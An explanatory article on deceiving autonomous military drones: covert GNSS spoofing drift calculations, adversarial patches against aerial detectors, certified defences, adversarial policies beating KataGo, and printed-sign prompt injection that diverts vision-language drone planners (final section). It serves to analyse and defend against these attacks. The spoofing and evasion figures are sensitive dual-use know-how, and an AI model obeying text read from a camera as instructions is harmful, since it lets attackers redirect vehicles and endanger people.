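Almost every drone carries inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. A radio signal cannot falsify these measurements the way it can falsify a satellite reading. The drone can estimate its position by adding up the measured motion, but small errors add up too. Infostart's *Az egész világ irigykedhet Ukrajna filléres „vaskupolájára”* (2026) puts the error of Russian weapons that lose satellite navigation at up to 2,000 metres per 100 kilometres. HotNews reports that Russia now lets its Shahed attack drones navigate this way from their last satellite fix towards a point in central Kyiv, where an error of a few hundred metres can mean hitting a different street.

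Autopilots therefore combine the two sources in a filter. At each step the filter predicts the position *p* from the inertial sensors, receives a satellite reading *z*, and computes the prediction error *r* = *z* − *p*. If *r* is too large, the filter rejects the reading. Otherwise it moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, to *p* + *Kr*, where *K* is the gain.

Suppose the errors normally have a standard deviation of 5 metres, the alarm threshold is 15 metres, the gain is 0.2 and a reading arrives every second. A false jump of 100 metres is 20 standard deviations, and the filter detects it at once.

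Now suppose that the false position drifts by 1 metre per second. The estimate falls further behind the false position until each correction matches the drift, which happens when 0.2 × *r* = 1, or *r* = 5 metres. The gap then stays at 5 metres, a third of the alarm level. After ten minutes the estimate is almost 600 metres wrong, and the autopilot, which keeps the estimate on course, has flown the drone that far off course. The drift alone never triggers the alarm. Random noise will push about one reading in 44 over the alarm level, compared with one in 370 when there is no attack, but a filter that treats these readings as isolated glitches will discard them and keep following the false signal.

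A better test averages the last *n* errors. If the errors are independent and normally average zero, the standard deviation of their average is 5/√*n* metres, so the designer can lower the alarm threshold to 15/√*n* metres. A steady error of 5 metres reaches that threshold after about 9 settled readings. A drift of 0.2 metres per second causes an error of only 1 metre, so it takes about 225 readings to reach the threshold, and by then the drone is about 45 metres off.

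A drift of *v* metres per second sets off the alarm after 9/*v*² seconds, when the drone is 9/*v* metres from where it should be. An enemy with ten minutes can move the drone at most about 73 metres without detection, using a drift of about 0.12 metres per second that stays below the alarm threshold until the end. Averaging has therefore cut the possible displacement from almost 600 metres to about 73. The designer cannot keep lowering the threshold by averaging for longer, because inertial sensors have small steady errors that would eventually set off the alarm.

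When satellite and inertial positions disagree, an autopilot's filter cannot determine which is wrong, and in peacetime it is usually the inertial estimate. The filter in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, rejects a jump at first but usually resets to the satellite position if the disagreement lasts about seven seconds, according to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* documentation. PX4, another open-source autopilot, also resets by default if it has no other source of position. Its dead-reckoning mode avoids such resets while other sensors, such as an airspeed sensor, still supply position or velocity. Neither PX4 mode can detect signals that were already false when the drone was switched on, because there is nothing earlier to compare them with.

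Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested slowly drifting false satellite navigation signals on eight simulated drones running ArduPilot. A shared drift of 20 centimetres per second displaced all eight by about 10 metres, and no built-in alarm went off in any of 20 runs. A separate monitor that smoothed the prediction errors over time detected drifts of 2 to 20 centimetres per second in every run. At half a centimetre per second, it detected the drift in one run in ten, the same as its false-alarm rate.

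Small position errors matter more when a learned policy uses the position. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) studied a policy that chooses a drone's velocity from a depth image and from the distance and direction to its destination. A false position changes the distance and direction, and can therefore change the chosen velocity, even when the depth image shows an obstacle correctly. They found that an attacker could use this to cause collisions even when the false positions stayed within the PX4 autopilot's tolerance.

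### Learned spoofing detectors

Researchers have also trained models to recognise spoofing from many features of the signal at once. One model, described in *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025), was 76 per cent accurate with one feature and 96 per cent with seven. The detectors in *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) were also highly accurate, but in tests on simulated attacks.

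These models do less well in unfamiliar places. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five detectors of gradual spoofing, trained for road vehicles, in a new location without retraining them. All five missed fewer than 0.2 per cent of the attacks, but they raised false alarms on 9 to 13 per cent of normal observations. If 10 observations in 1,000 are false, such a detector flags those 10 and at least 89 genuine ones, so about nine alarms in ten are mistaken. A follow-up, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), did better on new data. In a continuous run, the test closest to a mission, its detector confirmed both spoofing events, but false alarms and delays increased.

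A drone that abandons satellite navigation at every alarm would often do so when no enemy is present, and an enemy could trigger alarms on purpose. How the drone responds to an alarm therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

### Matching the ground to a map

A drone can use a camera to find its position without relying on satellite navigation or a running estimate of its own movement. It stores satellite photographs of the region, finds the one that most resembles the view below, and then matches individual features to calculate its location. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) describes this method using a downward-facing camera and publicly available imagery. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by comparing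 live camera images with stored terrain photographs, probably because Ukraine has disrupted satellite navigation so effectively.

Suppose the imaginary drone gets map positions whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres, and raises an alarm when they differ from its own estimate by 30 metres. A false signal that drifts by 1 metre per second triggers the alarm after about 30 seconds, and one that drifts by 0.2 metres per second triggers it after about 150 seconds. In both cases the drone is only about 30 metres off when the alarm is triggered, because the map position doesn't follow the false signal.

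That holds only while the map positions stay fixed. Park and Yoo's study of slow drifts considers a reference that can drift at up to γ without an attack. Over a flight of length *T*, the designer has to tolerate a disagreement of γ*T*. In the worst case, the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack and masks another γ*T* of the attack's drift. An attack that starts at time *t* is therefore detectable only if its speed exceeds 2γ/(1 − *t*/*T*), plus an allowance for noise. In their simulations, a reference drifting at 1 centimetre per second left attacks of up to about 4 centimetres per second undetected.

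Unlike an alarm, an independent reference also tells the drones where they are. When Park and Yoo gave four of the eight simulated drones an independent reference, the other four could locate themselves to within 0.39 metres by measuring their distances from those four, despite 10 metres of false drift.

Matching on real terrain is less dependable. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) calls vision-only localisation far from mature and reports that its own system eventually failed on one route. *SatFix* (2026) can recover position and heading from a single slanted photograph, but only if the drone's region is already known. If the drone uses a spoofed position to choose that region, the camera no longer provides an independent check.

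Learned matching can also be attacked through the camera. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) concludes that visual localisation systems have virtually no protection against carefully designed attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) proposes adding a detector for manipulated images, so that the vehicle can switch to a safer way of navigating when a match seems unreliable. An enemy attacking a drone in flight this way would have to alter what the camera sees, as with attacks on target recognition. If the drone uses both satellite navigation and terrain matching, the enemy has to falsify both and make the two false positions agree.

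## Can its target recognition be deceived by altered objects?

Even with genuine orders and a correct position, the imaginary drone will attack the wrong vehicle if its recogniser mistakes it for a tank. An enemy doesn't need access to the drone to cause this mistake, or to make the recogniser miss a real tank. Paint, a printed sheet or a net on the vehicle may be enough.

Researchers have hidden cars from aerial detectors with printed sheets, though under conditions that favoured the attacker. Training can make a detector much harder to fool this way. Mathematical guarantees exist too, but they cover only small patches and don't apply to a good decoy.

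### Small changes that add up

A recogniser turns an image *x*, stored as a long list of numbers, into an output *f*(*x*). During training, engineers measure how wrong the output is with a loss function *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *y* is the correct answer, and adjust the model's parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to make the loss large. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, write the attacker's problem as

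max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), over all changes δ in Δ,

where Δ is the set of changes the attacker is able to make. It might contain every change that alters each pixel only slightly. For an adversarial patch, it contains any change at all inside one small area and none outside it.

Slight changes to an image can fool a recogniser because their effects add up over many numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a very simple recogniser computes its "tank" score by multiplying each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one step of an ordinary digital image. If an attacker changes every number by 0.004 in whichever direction raises the score, it rises by about 6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.02. Real recognisers are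 more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of one can still calculate which way to change each number.

The attacker therefore needs a model to calculate with. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US Department of Defense from about 2022, measured how much knowledge of the target model helps an attacker. The study's small test model classified 73 per cent of tiny photographs correctly. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut this to 8 per cent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the design, and who built a substitute model, still cut it to 18 per cent. These attackers could alter every pixel, which nobody can do by painting an object, but the result suggests that keeping a model secret gives limited protection. A model may also not stay secret for long in war. The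 Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried its software unencrypted, and Scaleout's drone uses a detector whose design is public.

### From the screen to a car roof

An attacker who prints a patch cannot set pixel values directly. The patch will look larger or smaller depending on distance, it will turn and tilt, sunlight and shadow will change its colours, and the printer cannot reproduce every colour in the first place. The attacker therefore looks for a patch *p* that causes a large loss on average:

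max E[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *p*)), *y*)], over all printable patches *p*.

Here *t* places the patch in the scene with a random size, angle and brightness, and E is the average over those conditions. A patch that works on average can still fail in a particular view. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best when the wearer faced the camera and less well from 30 degrees to either side.

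A patch becomes less effective with distance because the camera must resolve its pattern. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, a patch 1.2 metres long spans 40 pixels at 30 metres, 20 pixels at 60 metres and 4 pixels at 300 metres.

Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at altitudes of up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three detectors. When they inserted the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions confused the detectors at low altitude, for example by making one Jeep register as two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres). They concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, and that such attacks posed less risk to the department than academic research implied.

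They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would still expose the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the patch fails independently in each frame, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so failures probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

The height limit did not apply to every attack. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already reduced a detector's confidence from heights of 40 and 60 metres. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone. They used these images and complete knowledge of the model to compute patches against YOLOv3, an older detector from the same family as the one in Scaleout's drone. They then put a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three of their own cars, or laid three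 long strips on the ground around a car, and filmed again.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reuses these physical measurements and compares them with new digital tests on the street images. Woo and Lee trained YOLOv3 on more than 25,000 overhead images of cars and optimised patches for three positions, with patches of random colours as a control. The table gives the share of confidence the detector lost and its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises as the detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones.

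| Position of patch | mAP, optimised patch | mAP, random patch | Confidence lost, digital | Confidence lost, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56.2 | – | – | – |
| On the roof | 6.0 | 20.0 | 73% | 66–80% in the street, 25–79% in the car park |
| Three strips around the car | 7.5 | 27.3 | 86% | 25–57% in the street |
| Two strips beside the car | 10.9 | 39.7 | 67% | Not tested |

The strips around the car reduced confidence most in the digital test, but when printed they did worse than the roof sheet. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which is disturbed by small placement errors and changes of viewpoint, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car. Relying on a digital test can therefore lead to the wrong attack being judged the most dangerous.

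They also conclude that preparing a patch for rain, snow and fog does not help the attacker. The roof patch reduced the detector's confidence by 54 per cent with this preparation and 73 per cent without it, which supports their conclusion. But mAP fell further with the preparation, from 6.0 to 4.1, so the results are inconclusive.

Lowering a detector's confidence doesn't always hide a car. If a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, the most effective printed patch would hide the car by lowering the score to about 0.18, but the least effective would lower it only to 0.67, and the detector would still report the car. Du and colleagues also computed each patch from images of the place where they would use it, taken from the same height as the test. RAND's team filmed in a desert, but two of its three detectors were trained on overhead images of built-up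 areas, and none of the three had a class for Jeeps. Differences in set-up may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

An attack drone differs from both set-ups because it flies towards its target. The patch grows in the image until the camera can resolve it, so RAND's football field is a poor guide. But the patch may start working too late. When Scaleout's drone loses sight of a target, it flies to where it last saw it, so a patch that takes effect only at 60 metres might not save a parked vehicle.

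All of these aerial tests tried to hide a vehicle. None made a harmless vehicle register as a target, which an enemy would need to do to turn the drone against its own side. The enemy would also have to get the pattern onto one of that side's vehicles.

### Training against patches

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while they train it. They choose the parameters θ to solve

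min E[max *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*)],

where the inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before and the average runs over the training images. At each step, the engineers compute a harmful change and then adjust the parameters so that the model gives the right answer anyway. This usually costs some accuracy on ordinary images, and the model may remain weak against kinds of attack that it didn't meet in training. Wang and colleagues cite an adversarially trained object detector whose mAP on clean images fell by 36 per cent. With only a few hundred images, their own attempts at adversarial training were so unstable that they left the results out.

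Their alternative, ARMOR, trains the detector without computing attacks. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector learns from the cars rather than the road around them. It also puts patches of random colours on the cars, so that a sheet on a roof affects detection less. A detector trained only on blacked-out images reports many objects that aren't there, because it learns to treat anything that isn't black as a car. A final stage of training therefore mixes the original images back in.

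The main test used 780 of the street images from Du and colleagues for training and 63 for testing. Wang and colleagues distinguish a transfer attack, in which the attacker knows nothing of the defence and computes the patch against the original public model, from a defence-aware attack, in which the attacker computes it against the defended model. They compared ARMOR with a detector given ordinary further training on the same images. The numbers are the average confidence each detector assigned to real cars.

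| Test | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transfer attack | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, defence-aware attack | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Drone over car park, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone over car park, transfer attack | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone over car park, defence-aware attack | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Street, printed patch, transfer attack | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
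| Moving toy cars, printed patch, transfer attack | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Most of the protection came from removing the background. Against the defence-aware attack in the street, random patches alone raised confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding blacked-out images raised it to 0.59. The final stage raised it to 0.62 and got rid of most of the false reports.

The other defences in the comparison scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against defence-aware attacks. For several of them, the attacker had computed the patch against the underlying detector without accounting for the added defence, so they faced an easier test than ARMOR did.

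ARMOR's average score of 0.62 is above the usual detection threshold of 0.5, but the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. If they are roughly normally distributed, about 27 per cent of the cars fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues also tried five variations of the defence-aware attack, and the strongest lowered the average to 0.48. They tested printed patches only with attackers who did not know about the defence, so it is still unknown how ARMOR would perform on a real road against an enemy who does. In tests with toy cars, which the researchers used to produce motion blur safely, ARMOR was much less confident than the ordinary detector when there was no patch, probably because blur changes the features of the car that ARMOR relies on.

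Defence-aware tests matter because many defences have looked strong until someone who knew how they worked attacked them. DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which started in 2020, made such tests easier to run. It delivered Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks against defences, and supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences that IBM had begun. It also produced APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, and teaching material from Google researchers. These tools can help developers find weak defences before an enemy does, but GARD did not produce a recogniser that withstands every patch. DARPA's later programme, SABER, tests attacks on military AI in the field.

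### Finding the patch, or using another sensor

Software can also look for a patch and cover it before the recogniser processes the image. Some methods search for areas with unusually dense detail, and others compress the image to blur fine patterns. Attackers already make printed patches smooth so that they still work when captured by a poor camera, and this also helps them withstand compression. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a leading method found and covered only one of two patches, and the recogniser still missed the car underneath.

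A printed pattern is not designed to affect radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested this idea with data from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth. Their system checked the camera's detections against radar and AIS, the radio messages in which ships report their identity and position. Adversarial patches made the camera's model report ships that did not exist, with an average confidence of about 0.50. Adversarial training lowered this confidence only to 0.43, but checking against the other sensors lowered it to zero because no radar or AIS contact matched the false ships.

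The cross-check was much less effective when the researchers falsified several AIS and radar signals together. With three false signals, it reduced average confidence in the false contacts from 0.80 to 0.69.

This experiment concerned false ships, but requiring sensors to agree also makes real ships easier to hide. Suppose an enemy can fool a drone's camera in 60 per cent of attempts and an added heat sensor in 20 per cent, independently. If the drone attacks only when both sensors report a tank, a false tank succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, but a real tank escapes in 68 per cent, because the enemy needs to fool only one sensor. If a report from either sensor is enough, a false tank succeeds in 68 per cent of attempts and a real tank escapes in 12 per cent. An owner who cares most about avoiding wrongful strikes should require agreement and accept that real tanks will be easier to hide.

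Radar recognition can be deceived too. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and the recogniser's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32. Retraining it on images with reflectors raised the score to 56. A drone's owner can often retrain it quickly against a known trick, but a trick that hides vehicles is hard to discover because the drone doesn't report the vehicles it misses.

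### What a certificate guarantees

Tests show only that the attacks someone tried have failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Randomised smoothing gives such a proof for almost any recogniser. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns the answer that the recogniser gives most often. Let *p*A be the probability of that answer and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image can alter the result if its total size is less than

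*R* = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The total size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. The proof works because a small shift of the original image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. An answer that was the most common by a wide margin must therefore remain the most common. In practice, the software estimates the two probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

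If σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A patch that covers 5 per cent of a 224 × 224 colour image contains about 7,526 numbers, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the patch shifts each number by 0.5, the total change is 0.5 × √7,526, or about 43, which is 37 times the guaranteed limit. The guarantee would cover a shift of 0.5 in only five numbers, fewer than two pixels. Extending it to the whole patch with the same probabilities would take noise with a standard deviation of almost 19, which would make everything in the picture unrecognisable.

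Smoothing is also slow because it can take thousands of runs of the model for each frame. At Scaleout's 30 milliseconds per run, 1,000 consecutive runs would take 30 seconds, in which its drone flies 600 metres.

Certificates for patches assume a limit on the area of a change, not on its total size. *PatchCleanser* (2021) covers parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides a patch of the assumed size wherever it lies. Suppose the recogniser gives the right answer on a clean image under every pair of masks, and an enemy then adds a patch. When one mask hides the patch, the recogniser still gives the right answer, whichever second mask the software adds. A mask that leaves the patch visible may lead to a wrong answer, but that answer changes when the software adds the mask that hides the patch, so the software can reject it.

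On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly, only slightly below the 84.8 per cent scored by the same kind of model without a defence. Against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, it guaranteed correct classification for 62.1 per cent of images, leaving more than a third without that guarantee.

The guarantee covers very few images when only a small detail separates the classes. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of traffic-sign images, depending on the model. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. When the team retrained the models on masked images, the certified share rose to between 53.5 and 60.0 per cent.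 With the defence running, the retrained models classified about 93 per cent of clean signs correctly, compared with 98 to 99 per cent for normally trained models without a defence. A weapon's recogniser could have the same difficulty telling a tank from a recovery vehicle on the same chassis, since a mask might hide the gun.

Certification took 666 runs of the model per image. Everyday use can take far fewer, because the software tries pairs of masks only when the answers under single masks disagree. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, avoid pairs by arranging the masks so that six of them hide any possible patch. They report 75.5 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet against the same size of patch, but their rule for settling disagreements seems to have a flaw. It accepts an answer that appears exactly six times, and otherwise takes the majority answer. If the recogniser also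 gives the right answer on one image where the patch is still partly visible, the right answer appears seven times, and a wrong majority can win. PatchCleanser's lower figure is therefore safer to rely on.

These methods classify whole images, whereas a drone must find objects within a scene. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) extends masking to object detectors and can guarantee, for some objects, that a patch cannot hide them completely. It reduced average precision on clean images by only about one point. Against a patch covering 1 per cent of the image, the guarantee held for 35 to 68 per cent of objects if the patch was well away from them, but only 12 to 23 per cent if the patch could lie on the object, where an enemy would put it. These figures count an object as found even if the detector marks only a tiny part of it.

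All three patch certificates assume a single patch, but an enemy can use several. They also describe performance on test images with known labels. In flight, the drone has no clean version of the scene and no correct label to compare with, so it cannot check whether the vehicle in front of it is one of the certified cases.

### Are decoys and camouflage cheaper?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an enemy often has cheaper, more practical and more effective options than adversarial attacks. This is plausible, since an enemy can use a net or a coat of mud without knowing anything about the drone's model, and either can also hide a vehicle from human observers. But the RAND study left decoys to future work and gave no costs for them. Its measured comparison of simple and sophisticated methods came from speech recognition. Slightly slowing a recording reduced a system's accuracy in identifying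 speakers from 82 to 32 per cent, while an adversarial attack reduced it only to 70 per cent. The comparison was hardly fair, because the attack was designed to disrupt transcription, not speaker identification.

The aerial tests offer better evidence, but it is mixed. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof patch of random colours lowered the detector's mAP from 56 to 20, and an optimised patch lowered it to 6. An enemy who knew nothing about the model could thus have achieved about 70 per cent of the optimised patch's effect. Wang and colleagues found that random patches become less effective once the owner trains the detector on local images. After this training, most of the detectors they tested kept an average confidence of 0.78 to 0.90 in cars with random patches, while optimised patches still lowered the ordinarily trained detector's confidence to 0.36 or less. An optimised patch may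 therefore be worth the extra work against a well-prepared drone, at least until the owner finds the patch and trains the detector against it.

An adversarial patch also leaves a vehicle free to drive and fight, which a heavy net may not. A decoy draws a warhead away from the real vehicle. None of the certificates helps against decoys, because they guarantee only that a limited change to an image will not change the answer, and a plywood tank is not a changed image of something else. If it looks like a tank from every direction in which the drone approaches, a recogniser that works from appearance alone will classify it as a tank, however well it is protected against patches. The drone would need other evidence to hold fire, such as a heat sensor that detects no warm engine, and the enemy can defeat that sensor by putting a heater inside the decoy.

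## Can an enemy steer its decisions by how it acts or what it says?

Enemy forces can exploit a drone's learned policy by how they move, without falsifying any sensor signal. If a language model directs the drone, they can also try to influence its decisions by holding up a sign with written instructions.

In games and simulators, specially trained opponents have beaten very strong policies, and retraining those policies helped only until someone trained a new opponent. Written signs have diverted simulated drones and a real robot car. Engineers have a better defence against signs than against trained opponents, because they can build the system so that it never treats text the camera reads as an order, but a sign can still mislead the drone about what it is looking at.

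### Opponents trained to find a weakness

An adversarial policy is trained to make a particular opponent perform badly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained several for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The runner and the ordinary blocker had learned by self-play, practising against current or older versions of each other. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, which made the runner move badly.

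To check that the blocker wasn't winning simply by getting in the way, the researchers hid its position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

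The attacker doesn't need to see inside the policy. In a two-player game, the next state, *T*(*s*, *a*, *b*), depends on the present state *s*, the attacker's action *a* and the victim's action *b*. If the victim follows a fixed policy π, then *b* is π(*s*), and the next state becomes *T*(*s*, *a*, π(*s*)), which depends only on *s* and *a*. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment and learn to beat it by ordinary trial and error. The attacker's training took 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' own training.

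Retraining the runner protected it from that blocker. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that beat the retrained runner by physically interfering with it.

### KataGo

The simulated robots were not very skilled, which might have explained their weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo plays far better than any human. They could run its neural network on any position but could not read its weights.

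The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected program, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. This second adversary, which loses to human amateurs, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

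KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. A runtime monitor that relied on this estimate would have raised the alarm too late.

KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and separately trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won and how many positions the program examined before each move.

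| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for the nine-round defence come from different adversaries. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games took less than 5 per cent as much computing to train as the victim, but it won only 4 per cent when the victim examined 4,096 positions. The defences made attacks harder without preventing them. Stopping a known attack took little computing. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

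### Why skill did not bring robustness

A policy's ordinary strength is its average chance of beating the opponents it usually meets. Its robustness is its chance of beating the hardest possible opponent. Training can bring the first close to 1 while leaving the second near zero.

Suppose a policy mishandles a situation that arises in one normal game in 10,000. Training provides few examples of the situation, and correcting the mistake would raise the policy's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent that can bring about the situation in nine games out of ten will win about that often.

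KataGo's training did not converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, although some idealised forms of self-play do. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays equally strong opponents that reason as it does may explore too little.

League training, which aims to make a policy harder to exploit by having it practise against a varied population of opponents, gave little protection in one experiment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it in the fighting game Street Fighter by freezing each finished policy and training an exploiter against it. The exploiters won about 94 per cent of the time against league-trained policies, and about as often against policies from a simpler two-player method.

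An attack can also come from a third party instead of the opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained third parties to disrupt a policy by their behaviour. An existing defence could stop a single known attacker in a two-player contest, but failed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number. In a war, the third party might be an enemy driving what looks like a civilian lorry.

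### From games to combat

A Go program should be easy to defend because it is superhuman, it trained from the start against an opponent trying to win, and the attacker can only place a stone or pass. Yet even examining 10 million positions per move, which takes KataGo more than an hour on good consumer hardware, did not stop the attack. A drone has less time to look ahead, and its policy has to deal with far more kinds of behaviour.

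However, an attacker needs many practice games, which requires a copy of the policy and a realistic simulator. A wrecked drone with unencrypted software could supply the copy. Without further training, the adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other Go programs. An owner could therefore make a captured copy less useful by updating policies often or using different ones across a fleet. But after studying the adversary's games, a human expert beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help, and people have since used the trick against several other programs. Soldiers might likewise learn a manoeuvre that works against many versions of a drone.

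These attacks all took place in games or simulators, but researchers are already flying policies trained in similar ways. *AgilePE* (2026) used self-play to train real drones to chase and evade each other, and reports that they coped with sensor noise and aerodynamic disturbances. An opponent trained against the finished policy would be a harder test. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that policies trained through self-play tend to overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. It describes a remedy that keeps older opponents in training and favours the harder ones.

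An enemy may not need a trained adversary to defeat some policies. The interceptor in *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) learned in simulation to catch intruders that fly at constant speed. The paper acknowledges that a real adversary would fly differently. An enemy pilot might escape the interceptor by varying speed.

### Vehicles that read signs

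A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Robot designers use such models as planners that turn an operator's order and a camera image into a list of actions. The model receives the order and any words in the image as parts of one input, and may follow the words in the image instead of the order. Prompt injection is an attack that passes off outside text as an instruction.

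Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether signs with text on them could mislead three kinds of vehicle software. One chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, another searched from the air for a particular police car, and the third drove a car. The attacker knew the task and the model's standing instructions but not its weights, and could query the model before putting a sign in its view. The researchers optimised the signs' wording and usually their colours, then tried them on new images. They also printed signs to test on a small robot car that had to stop behind an obstacle. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

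| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on the crowded roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Taking a civilian car for the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Wrong driving command | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |

In a separate flight simulation, a sign diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. With the robot car, GPT-4o's explanation listed a collision as a possible result of moving forward, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

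The police-car result matters most for a weapon because lettering on a civilian car made the software identify the car as the vehicle it was searching for, whereas the printed patches in the aerial tests described earlier only hid vehicles. However, the researchers added the lettering digitally to simulated images, and they chose the words knowing what the software was searching for.

GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL tested here are now old, and the best current models may do better. But a small drone that cannot rely on its radio link has to run its model on board, which limits the model's size. The models on the vehicles in Scout AI's demonstration had about 10 billion parameters.

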